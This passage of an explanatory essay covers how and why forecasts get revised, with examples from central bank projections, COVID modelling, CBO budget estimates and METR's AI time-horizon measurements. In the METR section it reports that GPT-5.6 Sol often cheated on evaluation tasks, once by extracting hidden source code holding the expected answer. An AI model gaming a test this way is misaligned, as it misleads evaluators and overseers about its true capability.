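A central bank may itself come to treat an old forecast as a promise. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025), a review of central bank practice, cites evidence that previously announced interest-rate paths may influence a bank's current decisions. A bank that delays a rate rise because it had forecast none makes its policy worse to match its old forecast.

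### What errors cost in a laboratory economy

One fear about conditional projections is that people will stop using them once they prove wrong. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, tested this with 168 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Each group of seven students formed a small economy. In every round, each student forecast the next round's inflation and output gap (the difference between what an economy produces and what it can sustain). The group's median forecasts went into equations that determined actual inflation and output, so expectations affected outcomes, as they do outside the laboratory. Students earned money for accuracy, and an error of one percentage point halved their score for that forecast.

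Some groups saw no projections. The others saw an automated central bank's projections for the next five rounds, each with an uncertainty band, and the instructions stressed that these were forecasts, not promises. Some of these groups saw projected interest rates, and others saw projected inflation and output. A third set saw inflation and output projections that the bank calculated by assuming that people partly extrapolate from the last round. The researchers counted a projection as credible when a student's own forecast was within 0.05 percentage points of the projected or implied value.

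| What the central bank projected | Share of inflation forecasts that matched it | Did larger errors reduce its use? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11%, by coincidence | |
| Interest rates | 13% | Yes |
| Inflation and output | 38% | No clear effect |
| Inflation and output, assuming people extrapolate | Over 40% | Yes, for inflation |

Students who saw only interest rates had to work out what those rates implied for inflation. Hardly any did, since the 13% match rate was barely above chance. Even fewer used the projection after the bank had made large errors. This suggests that people readily abandon a forecast that is hard to use.

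But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The projection that assumed extrapolation was as easy to copy as the plain one, and students copied it often, but they also drifted away from it after large errors. The size of the errors may matter as well. The bank's inflation projections missed by an average of 0.24 percentage points in the plain version, 0.33 when it published interest rates and 0.56 when it assumed extrapolation. The only projections that students kept using despite errors were also the most accurate, so the result doesn't show that a simple forecast can miss badly without losing credibility. It also can't show whether the warning that the projections were not promises helped, because every group that saw projections received it.

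The safer lesson is that a forecast should give the quantity people have to decide about. Students used the projection when it gave them that quantity. A school official can act on a forecast of inches of snow, but she can't do much with a forecast of air pressure, even if the snowfall follows from it.

### What consumers notice

Students in laboratory experiments see the bank's forecast errors every round, but most consumers never look them up. In *Consumers' approach to the credibility of the inflation forecasts*, Tura-Gawron (2019) studied forecasts published by the Bank of England from 1993 to 2016 and by Sweden's central bank from 1999 to 2016. She compared each one-year inflation forecast with the expectations consumers reported in surveys about two months later, and considered the forecast more credible when the gap was smaller. She examined whether the gap depended on how accurate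 earlier forecasts had been, how much the new forecast differed from previous ones, and how far it was from the bank's inflation target.

Past accuracy made no detectable difference to how close consumers' expectations were to the forecast, but the distance from the target and the size of the revisions did. Before 2009, expectations were further from the forecast when it had changed a lot. From 2009, when interest rates in both countries reached their floor near zero, larger revisions went with expectations that were closer to the forecast. Tura-Gawron suggests that consumers had become aware of the turbulence and preferred a forecast that responded to it. If she is right, revising a forecast lowers a forecaster's credibility in calm times and raises it in a crisis.

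The evidence for this attractive idea is thin. Each estimate for the later period rests on only about 30 forecasts, and the forecasts and expectations could both have been responding to the same news about prices. If petrol prices rose, for example, the bank would have raised its forecast, and consumers would have expected more inflation without having heard of the forecast. Credibility in this sense also isn't the same as trust, and nobody asked the consumers whether they trusted the bank.

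Tura-Gawron also concluded that consumers ignore the interest-rate assumption behind a forecast. The two banks based their forecasts on different assumptions at different times, and the Bank of England published two versions side by side, but the same features of the forecasts mattered whichever assumption the bank had used. Many consumers had probably never come across the assumption, and either way, stating it in the notes to a chart did not get it across to the public.

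### Projections that lean towards the target

If people expect low inflation, firms raise prices less, and inflation tends to be lower. A central bank could therefore publish a forecast that it doesn't quite believe in the hope of making it come true. Ahrens and colleagues tested this with another 168 participants, most of them students, at a laboratory in Berlin. After eight rounds, the best forecaster in each group of seven took over the central bank's forecasts. In some groups, the others saw this person's projections. Before publishing, the forecaster saw an honest computer forecast and the figure that would bring inflation straight to the target if everyone expected it, and could publish either or anything in between. In other groups, an algorithm made a similar compromise.

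The biased projections steadied the economy, cutting inflation's average squared distance from the target by about two-thirds compared with groups that saw no projections. Late in the experiment, the researchers put every economy through four bad shocks in a row. Three of the six economies without projections fell into a deflationary spiral, in which falling prices and falling expectations drive each other down, but only two of the other 18 did. In one of those two, the central banker had published the honest forecast during the recession, and it showed a spiral. In the other, participants had seen random numbers as projections for the previous 20 rounds.

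Credibility still depended on accuracy. Participants were more likely to adopt a projection when the last one had been close to the outcome, and the random numbers had almost no influence. When the recession began, the algorithm's score on the researchers' credibility index fell from 0.9 to 0.5 out of 1. Ahrens and colleagues conclude that a bank should give up some credibility for stability, and that fully truthful projections may be harmful in a crisis.

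The argument applies only where belief affects the outcome, as with inflation but not storms. Even for inflation, the experiment left out what is probably the greatest harm, because no one told the participants afterwards that the bank had skewed its forecasts, and the game ended after 37 rounds. A real central bank publishes for decades, and economists and former staff will eventually work out what it did. People would then ask of every revision what the bank wanted them to believe, which is the loss of relational trust that Earle describes. The researchers remark that no central bank would risk its reputation by trying such deception in the field. A bank that wants people to expect 2% can instead publish its honest forecast, state its 2% target, and explain how it would get there.

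### Rate paths, fan charts and scenarios

To forecast inflation, a central bank has to assume something about its own interest rate. The simplest of the three assumptions Coroneo compares is that the rate stays where it is, but this is least realistic in a crisis, when people need the forecast most. The European Central Bank and the Bank of England assume instead that rates will follow the path financial markets expect, but markets are often wrong. In 2010 and 2011 they expected the Bank of England to raise rates and it did not, and in the years before she wrote they kept expecting lower rates than the Bank set.

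The market assumption also makes forecasts easy to misread. If markets expect deep cuts that the bank does not intend to make, the published forecast will show more inflation than the bank expects. Like the figure of 510,000 deaths, it describes a future that the authorities mean to prevent. The forecast will also change if traders change their minds, even though the bank's view of the economy has stayed the same.

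The bank's remaining option is to use the interest-rate path it thinks most likely and publish it. New Zealand's central bank has done so since 1997, and Norway's and Sweden's followed in the 2000s. The Federal Reserve has published its officials' individual projections since 2012, in a chart called the dot plot. A published path shows readers which interest rates the inflation forecast assumes, but not what would happen if rates differed.

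A fan chart of inflation shows a central forecast widening into shaded bands, but it doesn't show what the forecast depends on. The bands show how far inflation might stray from the forecast for many reasons combined, while the interest rate assumption appears only in the notes. If inflation ends up near the edge of the fan, a reader can't tell from the chart whether oil prices rose, the bank set a different rate, or the model was wrong.

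In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. According to Coroneo, he found that its fan charts had "weak" conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He recommended dropping them and giving less emphasis to the central forecast and more to alternative scenarios, which describe different courses for the economy and can include the Bank's likely response. For example, a scenario might show energy prices doubling, the interest rate the Bank would then set, and the resulting inflation. If energy prices did double, people would recognize the Bank's next decision as the one it had described.

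Coroneo doubts that scenarios can replace fan charts. Someone has to choose which risks to turn into scenarios, and the omitted ones may matter more. Covering more risks takes more scenarios, which eventually obscure the main message. Investors might also fixate on one dramatic scenario and ignore the central forecast. She would publish both scenarios and fan charts, using scenarios to explain particular risks and probabilities to show the whole range of outcomes.

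Her objections are sound, but the Imperial College case suggests that scenarios do more to protect a forecaster who later has to explain a change. If the front page of the March report had carried the table of three policies, a journalist could have seen on 25 March which row Britain had moved to. A band around a single number could not have shown that, and one wide enough to cover both 20,000 and 510,000 would have given a minister almost no useful information. Scenarios can't prevent misquotation, though. The March report included them, and people quoted the worst one on its own.

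### The case against publishing a path

Many central bankers resist publishing the interest rate they expect to set, mainly because they worry that people will take it as a statement of intent despite any caveats. Bernanke did not recommend a dot plot for the Bank of England. Coroneo reports that he thought publishing rate forecasts could be highly "consequential" and left the matter for later discussion. Critics can also hold a published path against the bank. If the bank raises rates faster than the path showed, it must explain the difference as well as the inflation that caused it, and some officials may prefer to put off the rise.

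The laboratory results partly support this side, since students who saw only projected interest rates made little use of them. In earlier experiments that Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen describe, when only a few participants in a group used the projected rates at first, the announcement confused the others and expectations became less stable.

Coroneo, however, cites studies that found that markets were less uncertain about US interest rates after the Federal Reserve began publishing its dots. Both findings can be true, because bond traders interpret interest rates for a living and the students did not. A published path seems most useful to professionals, and a household deciding on a mortgage needs something simpler.

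Coroneo proposes that the bank's staff, rather than the officials who set the rate, produce the forecast and the interest-rate path behind it. Staff can estimate what the committee will probably do without binding it, because they have no power to make promises. She notes that policymakers in Canada, Norway, Sweden and New Zealand are less involved in the forecasts than those at the Bank of England, and that the forecasts include each central bank's own likely response. Some listeners would still treat the staff's path as a leak of the committee's plans. But if the committee departed from it, everyone could see that the staff had misjudged the committee, which is less damaging than the committee seeming to go back on its word.

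### How to state the conditions

The forecaster should begin by naming the assumptions the forecast depends on, in the same sentence as the number. A condition in a footnote is easy to lose when someone copies the figure into a headline or a ministerial briefing. She doesn't need to list every assumption. The Imperial model contained dozens, including how many people work in each office, and almost none would have helped a minister.

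The assumptions worth naming are those that could change and would greatly alter the forecast if they did. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a plausible range from 0.4% to 1.4%. In an epidemic that nobody tries to stop, deaths rise in proportion to that percentage, so the forecast of 510,000 deaths could have been anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000. The choice of policy could reduce it to under 20,000. Because policy made the larger difference, a minister needed to hear about it before the fatality rate.

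How much a forecast depends on an assumption can differ between scenarios. How far the epidemic had already advanced has little effect on the final death toll if nobody intervenes, since the virus infects most people in the end, but it has a large effect if a lockdown starts on a fixed day. The Imperial team assumed that each infected person infected 2.4 others in about six and a half days, so infections doubled roughly every five days. If the epidemic was five days further along than they thought, about twice as many people had the virus when the lockdown began, and the first wave would kill about twice as many. Ferguson could have given this rough calculation in March, and it concerns the assumption that turned out to be wrong.

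Which conditions to state also depends on the audience. A minister choosing between a lockdown and milder measures needs the death toll under each, but not the forecaster's guess about which she will choose. A hospital manager does not set the policy but must order beds now, so he needs that guess, either as a probability for each policy or as one forecast that averages over them. Forecasters who work for a government may find it awkward to publish the chance that ministers will act. They can at least say that their forecast applies to only one policy, so that the manager knows to ask about the others.

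Finally, the forecaster should say what she is not promising. On 25 March, a forecaster who did all this might have said, "If Britain keeps locking down whenever cases rise, until there is a vaccine, we expect fewer than 20,000 deaths. If the epidemic is five days ahead of our estimate, that figure could double. We are not predicting that the government will keep these measures in place." A central bank controls the condition its forecast depends on, so it has to be blunter. It could say that it expects to hold its rate at 1% for two years, that it would raise the rate sooner if inflation passed 3%, and that nobody should borrow on the assumption that the rate will stay at 1%.

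No experiment has compared a statement of this kind with a bare number when conditions later change. The argument for it rests on the Imperial case and on the evidence that people rarely look for the conditions themselves. It also lets the forecaster explain, when the number next moves, whether one of the named conditions has changed or whether she now expects something different under the same conditions. The jump in IHME's forecast in May 2020 had both causes, since states were easing their distancing rules while the institute was updating its death model. In such cases, she has to work out how much of the change came from each.

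## Working out why the forecast changed

Forecasters should find out why a forecast changed before anyone outside sees the new number. Those who give only some of the reasons, as IHME did in its May 2020 press release, will look evasive if they have to add others later.

She can start by rerunning the old forecast with the old data, code and assumptions, which should give the old number. If it doesn't, something has changed that she doesn't know about, and any explanation she gives will be partly a guess. She needs the data as they stood on the day of the forecast, because statistical offices keep revising figures such as economic growth after publishing them, a problem that Coroneo discusses. She will have those data only if she kept a copy. If her method involves chance, such as simulating thousands of possible futures, she should also run the old forecast several times to see how far the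 number moves when nothing has changed.

### Six things that can change

Once she can reproduce the old number, she can change one thing at a time and see what happens.

| What changed | How the forecaster can tell |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The old method gives a different number on the new data |
| Method | The new method gives a different number on the old data |
| A mistake, now corrected | The old calculation did not do what she meant it to do |
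| Definition or summary figure | Her probabilities are the same, but the headline number describes a different event or a different point in the distribution |
| Conditions | An assumption behind the old forecast no longer holds |
| Forecaster | People joined or left, and those who stayed gave the same answers |

A decision-maker needs to know why a forecast changed to interpret it correctly. If the snow forecast rises because a colder air mass arrived, the school has learned something new about the weather and should prepare. A forecast can also change because of a new method, which may describe the world better even if nothing in the world has changed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.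 A minister who heard only that the predicted date was now later might conclude that AI companies had run into trouble.

If a forecaster describes a correction as an improvement in method to avoid embarrassment, outsiders who later find the mistake will doubt her honesty as well as her arithmetic. Calling every improvement a correction also damages trust, because people who relied on the earlier forecasts will think they should never have done so.

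Some reporters covering Ferguson mistook changed conditions for a change of mind. A forecaster can make the opposite and more convenient mistake of blaming changed conditions for her own error. To check, she can rerun the old forecast under the conditions that occurred. If the rerun doesn't give the new number, something else is wrong.

A change of forecaster is easy to miss when the forecast is a panel's median. Suppose five experts expect an event in 2029, 2030, 2031, 2035 and 2040, so the median is 2031. If the expert who said 2029 leaves and her replacement says 2036, the median moves four years later, to 2035, even though nobody has changed their mind. Comparing answers only from people who responded both times would reveal this.

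Revisions often have several causes. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an estimate of how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its models. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months. Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The newer models are new evidence, but the estimate also came from a different organisation. Recalculating METR's figure without the newer models would show whether they account for the whole difference.

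Five days later the AI Futures Project published its own estimate, 1.7, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It covered only the acceleration from using AI in the research, which METR had guessed was about 80% of the total. The definition had changed, much as it did when newspapers compared a mode with a median for *AI 2027*, but someone who read 1.9 one week and 1.7 the next could easily think the estimate had fallen.

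### The same models, measured again

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on METR's time horizons. METR gives an AI model a set of software tasks and records how often it completes each one. METR also measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

A time horizon is a measurement, not a forecast, which makes it useful for learning to tell apart the causes of a changed estimate. The same version of a model does not get better between two tests, so if METR's two estimates differ, the difference must come from how METR measured.

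| Model | One estimate | Another estimate | What METR did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (a late-2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | Changed the tasks and testing software |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | Changed the tasks and testing software |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | Changed the tasks and testing software |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 14 h 30 min | 11 h 59 min | Corrected a mistake in fitting a curve |
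| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 71 hours, or over 270 | Treated cheating differently |

The estimates for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 changed in January 2026, when METR (2026) switched to different testing software and expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks. Many of these had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that a model could exploit, so the change of method also corrected some mistakes. METR attributes the new estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The change for Opus 4.5 was small compared with the uncertainty, since the confidence interval around the old estimate ran from under two hours to about 21 hours.

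In METR's new version, older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose. This steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project gave the switch to the new version as one reason its forecast dates had moved earlier. The group treated this as new data, but part of the change came from METR's new method.

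A forecaster who relies on someone else's figures can catch a new method or a correction by checking whether the figures for past dates have moved, since new evidence usually adds points to the end of a series instead. METR keeps a dated log of changes in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most entries begin with "Added" and name new models, but the entry for 3 March 2026 begins with "Corrected".

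That correction concerned the curve METR fits to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, METR puts the model's chance of success at 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure penalized high values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a model that completes 80% of two-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at eight hours if β is 1, but at about 9.3 hours if β is 0.9.

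The mistake inflated the strongest models' horizons because the suite has few tasks long enough to show where their success rate falls below half. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours, as Aigazine had reported, to just under 12.

The three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from a single evaluation in June 2026. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR (2026) considers none of these a robust measurement. The choice of how to count cheating could also distort later comparisons. If OpenAI released an equally skilled version that cheated less and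 solved some of those tasks honestly, its measured horizon would rise under METR's usual rule, and a forecaster might mistake this for an improvement in ability.

Estimates can differ because of reasonable choices of method. About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. METR suspects that this drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Using other plausible curves changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. If METR adopted one of these alternatives, it would be changing its method, not correcting a mistake. In January, METR (2026) had already published a warning from one of the measure's main authors that many people overstate its precision.

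The growth rate can be steadier than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accounted for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This suggests that forecasters who extrapolate the growth rate have less to worry about than those who need a model's exact horizon. But the January change of tasks moved the doubling time by more than 10%, so some changes of method can affect the growth rate more. Doublings also don't all represent the same progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

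METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest evaluations. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Before updating a forecast with the new figures, a forecaster should compare the old and new estimates for any model that has both.

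### Dividing the change between causes

When several things have changed at once, a forecaster can build a bridge, a calculation that goes from the old forecast to the new one by changing one thing at a time and attributing the movement at each step to that change.

Suppose a forecaster's median date for a new technology moves from 2034 to 2031. She has collected new data and rebuilt her model since the last forecast, so she runs the old and new models on both the old and new data.

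| Median date | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 2034 | 2032 |
| New method | 2034.5 | 2031 |

If she changes the data first, the new data move the median from 2034 to 2032, and the new method then moves it to 2031. If she changes the method first, the new method delays the median by half a year, to 2034.5, and the new data then bring it forward by 3.5 years, to 2031. Both accounts use the same four runs, but the order of the changes determines whether the new method appears to bring the date forward or push it back.

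The order in which she applies the two changes matters because they affect each other. Separately, the new data move the median two years earlier and the new method moves it half a year later, a net shift of 1.5 years, but the median actually moved three years earlier. The other 1.5 years appear only when she applies the new method to the new data, perhaps because the new model gives more weight to recent results, which were striking.

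The same thing happens in the AI Futures Project's spring update. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time in which horizons double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon (the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five) that he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years of human work to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. Lowering the requirement therefore saves almost nine months at the old rate but only about six at the new one. (This is a plain extrapolation, and the group's own model is more complicated.)

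A common solution is to average each cause's effect over the possible orders. In the example, the data's share is the average of 2 and 3.5 years, or 2.75, and the method's share is the average of 1 and −0.5, or 0.25. This gives each cause its separate effect plus half of the 1.5 years that arise only when the two are combined. The shares add up to the full three years and don't depend on which cause is counted first.

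The even split is a convention, and nothing in the four runs shows that the data caused exactly half of the joint effect. The average also makes the new method look unimportant by giving it a share of three months, even though the median would have been 2032 without it. Two causes need four runs and five need 32, so a forecaster with many small changes should group them.

She can also choose the order that answers her audience's question. If someone asks whether anything has happened since the last forecast, she can show the effect of the new data by rerunning the old data with the new method. She can then say that she would have forecast 2034.5 last time, and compare that with 2031. Companies do something similar when they change their accounting rules and restate last year's profits. Corrections should come first, because the old forecast without its mistake is the one she should have published,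 and she can measure the other changes from there.

METR published the four numbers needed for a real bridge for o3, an OpenAI model.

| 50% time horizon of o3, in minutes | Old testing software | New testing software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the software adds 3. If the software changes first, it subtracts 16 minutes and the tasks then add 41. Averaging the two orders gives 31.5 minutes for the tasks and −6.5 for the software. The new software made almost no difference on the tasks METR now uses, although its average suggests that it lowers o3's result. Counting the change in tasks first is therefore more useful for interpreting the current figures.

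These steps are also small compared with the uncertainty. The confidence interval for the original 94-minute estimate ran from 49 to 171 minutes, although METR notes that such intervals overstate the variation between runs on the same tasks. A bridge should include an entry for random variation whenever rerunning the old forecast gives a different number.

A forecaster can often break down the share due to data by source. Suppose a nowcasting model, which estimates current conditions from the latest figures, expects retail sales to rise by 0.5% and they rise by 0.2%. If the model multiplies surprises in retail sales by 0.4, its estimate of economic growth falls by 0.12 percentage points. Had sales risen by 0.5% as expected, the estimate would not have moved, even if newspapers had described the rise as strong. The bridge therefore shows the effect of each release's surprise on the estimate.

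### A published bridge

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, publishes breakdowns of the changes between its long-run projections into legislative, economic and technical ones. In February 2026 it projected that federal deficits from 2026 to 2035 would total $1.4 trillion more than it had projected in January 2025. One purpose of its openness, according to CBO (2026), is to help people judge how its estimates would change if policies or circumstances were different.

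The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington research group, broke the change down further in *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026). The table below arranges its figures by cause and part of the budget. A plus sign means a larger deficit, so lower tax revenue has a plus sign. The figure for technical changes to interest comes from subtraction, and the bottom row is the sum of the others.

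| Change in the ten-year deficit ($ billion) | Revenue | Spending | Interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative | +4,867 | −2,182 | +742 | +3,427 |
| Economic | −573 | +339 | +938 | +704 |
| Technical | −4,246 | +1,968 | −469 | −2,747 |
| All causes | +48 | +125 | +1,211 | +1,384 |

The legislative changes are changes in conditions, because CBO's projections assume that tax and spending laws will generally stay the same. When Congress cuts taxes, that assumption no longer holds, so the $3.4 trillion is not evidence that CBO forecast badly. Part of it depends on CBO's conventions, though. According to American Action Forum (2026), CBO assumes that defence spending will grow with inflation, so a higher figure for 2026 raised its projections for every year to 2035.

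The economic changes come from a new forecast of variables such as inflation and interest rates, so they are mostly new evidence. Technical changes are everything else. Most of the extra revenue in the $2.7 trillion of technical changes came from tariffs that the president had imposed without new legislation, though a reader might take the label to mean that CBO had refined its models. AEI, a think tank, notes that the category also includes immigration policies that the executive introduced on its own. The difference between a change in CBO's method and a change in the president's policy is important to a member of Congress, and the technical category includes both.

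The tariffs also show why the cause of a revision affects what to expect next. A better model would probably stay in place, but a president or a court can reverse a tariff. According to CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy*, changes in trade policy through 31 July 2026 had added $0.9 trillion to projected deficits for 2027 to 2036. Someone who had attributed the February figure to a refinement of the model would not have expected that.

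The table also supports two summaries of the same revision. AEI correctly emphasized that most of the increase came from $1.2 trillion in extra interest payments. It is also correct that new laws added far more than the whole increase and that technical changes offset much of it. Total revenue barely changed, but only because tax cuts and tariffs almost cancelled each other out. Reporting only the totals for revenue, spending and interest would hide the two largest changes.

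The problem of order also arises with interest. New laws increase the debt, and the new economic forecast raises the interest rate on it. The cost of paying the higher rate on the additional debt results from both causes, like the joint effect of data and method in the earlier example, and CBO has to assign it somewhere.

### When a bridge misleads

METR can retest a model on the old tasks, and CBO can apply the old tax laws to its new economic forecast. A forecaster who relied on judgement can't do this, because she can't forget the new evidence and forecast again. If someone asks afterwards how much of the change came from each cause, she has to reconstruct an answer. She will probably remember the reasons that are easiest to defend, and a breakdown with precise numbers will make her reconstruction look like a calculation.

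In its spring update, the AI Futures Project listed the reasons its forecast had changed without giving each a share of the change. Two of the reasons were the switch to METR's new version and a revised doubling time, which the group based partly on the faster trend in that version. Giving each a share would have risked counting the same change twice. Kokotajlo also lowered the model's requirement for automating coding because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and that could count as a change in either method or evidence.

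Lifland and colleagues used a method closer to a calculation in November. METR's report implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of the group's model, from August, had put the probability of at least that speed-up by November below 4%. The group kept the model and discarded every simulated future that did not match the reported speed-up. In the remaining simulations, the median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. When the group also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

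This resembles running the old method on the new data, but it depends on the few simulated futures in which the old model happened to be right. If a model thought an event very unlikely and the event happened, the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues listed possible reasons why their model was wrong, but said they could not reach strong conclusions. An accurate bridge from the old forecast to the new one would have needed an entry for the part of the change nobody could explain.

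Outsiders sometimes can't check the evidence behind a changed forecast. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A forecaster who updates on such a report can say how much she changed her forecast, but people who haven't seen the redacted evidence can't tell whether it justified the change.

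Forecasters can also leave out a useful bridge because the total hardly moved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) barely changed its dates but added new ways of forecasting when AI would automate coding, including one based on AI companies' revenue. If the new methods had moved the date by a year in one direction and new data had moved it by a year in the other, the headline would have looked the same. Running all four combinations of old and new methods and data is therefore worthwhile even when the old and new forecasts agree.

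Forecasters who rely on judgement can prepare for these questions by keeping records as they go. Coroneo reports that Bernanke recommended this to the Bank of England, whose staff and policymakers use judgement to adjust their models' results substantially. He warned that improvised adjustments might hide deeper problems in the models, and detailed records would let the Bank trace later errors back to them. A forecaster could write down the date the model gives with the new data, then record each adjustment and her reason for it before looking at the next piece of evidence. The adjustments would still depend on their order, but she would not have to rely on memory.

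A forecaster who has no such record can still rank her reasons for the change. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest source of their November revision without giving a percentage. A decision-maker then knows what to watch, since a later finding that METR had overestimated the speed-up should move the forecast back.

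## Checking whether the forecast moves too much or too little

A forecaster can have a good reason for every revision and still revise by the wrong amount. She may react a little too strongly to each week's news, so that her forecast swings back and forth, or a little too weakly, so that it creeps in one direction for months. Either habit can show up in a long record of her forecasts, but not in a single revision. Anyone who has kept the old forecasts can check them, even without knowing much about the subject.

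### The next change should average zero

Suppose that on Monday a forecaster sees an even chance that cold air will arrive overnight. On Tuesday, she will put the chance of heavy snow at 70% if the cold air has arrived and 10% if it hasn't. Her forecast on Monday should be the average of the two, 40%. If she publishes 20%, she expects to raise the forecast by 20 points on average, and she already knows enough to raise it.

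The probability a forecaster gives today should equal the average of the probabilities she might give tomorrow, each weighted by how likely she is to give it. If she expects tomorrow's forecast to be higher on average, today's is too low.

The rule concerns the average change, so people may still be able to guess the direction of the next one. A forecaster who is 90% sure of snow will probably be surer tomorrow. If tomorrow's data settle the question, she has a 90% chance of going up by 10 points and a 10% chance of going down by 90, so the average change is zero. Nine small rises for every large fall are therefore no reason to think that her earlier forecasts were too low.

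### Forecasts that creep

The rule also applies to forecasts of quantities such as inflation, if the published figure is the forecaster's average expectation. The economist William Nordhaus turned it into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). A forecast that already contains all the available information should change only when something new arrives, so past revisions should not help anyone predict the next one. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones.

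A forecast moves too little when the forecaster responds to news in instalments. If news should cut a growth forecast from 2% to 1%, but the forecaster lowers it by 0.25 percentage points each quarter, a reader can guess the third cut after seeing the second. The delay also means that a finance minister who would cut spending if expected growth fell below 1.2% doesn't see such a forecast until the fourth cut, three quarters late.

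Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news about the economy and financial markets, while the consensus, the average across forecasters, underreacts. This can happen when forecasters learn things at different times. Suppose some news justifies raising an inflation forecast by one point. Five of ten forecasters hear it in January and raise their forecasts by 1.2 points. The other five haven't heard it yet, so the consensus rises by only 0.6 points, which is 0.4 too little even though everyone who heard the news overreacted. A decision-maker who follows a panel's average should therefore expect it to lag behind events, and shouldn't take the lag as a sign that each member is cautious.

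A forecaster who has made no mistake can also revise in the same direction every time. Suppose interest rates have fallen to 2%, and she thinks they are equally likely to stay there or return to 4%, so she forecasts 3%. If rates stay at 2%, she will lower her forecast year after year as evidence builds up, and each forecast will have been too high. If rates return to 4%, she will raise it instead. An economist who later studies only what happened will see a pattern that the forecaster could not have known in advance.

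Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, show that this kind of learning can produce all the main anomalies in average professional forecasts, including errors that can be predicted from past revisions. They fitted their model to forecasts of interest rates and to the CBO's forecasts of economic growth. In 2022 slides on the same work, Farmer and colleagues warn that errors that look predictable in hindsight were not necessarily obvious mistakes that anyone could have fixed at the time.

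Nordhaus's result is harder to attribute to bad luck, since one unlucky episode is unlikely to account for 50 tests out of 51. But oil prices affect both energy use and the economy, so the 51 tests were not independent. A forecaster who finds the same pattern in her own record should check whether it appears on unrelated questions. If it does, she is probably revising her forecasts too slowly.

### Comparing movement with learning

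One test for probability forecasts catches swings as well as creeping. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) compare how much a forecast has moved with how much the forecaster's uncertainty has fallen. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the probability is 50% and is zero when the forecaster is certain either way. If the forecaster updates correctly, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

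To prove this, call today's probability *p* and tomorrow's *q*. By the rule above, the average of *q* is *p*, so the average of (*q* − *p*)² is the average of *q*² minus *p*². The average fall in uncertainty, from *p*(1 − *p*) to *q*(1 − *q*), is also the average of *q*² minus *p*², because the average of *q* cancels with *p*. Since the two are equal every day, they are equal in total.

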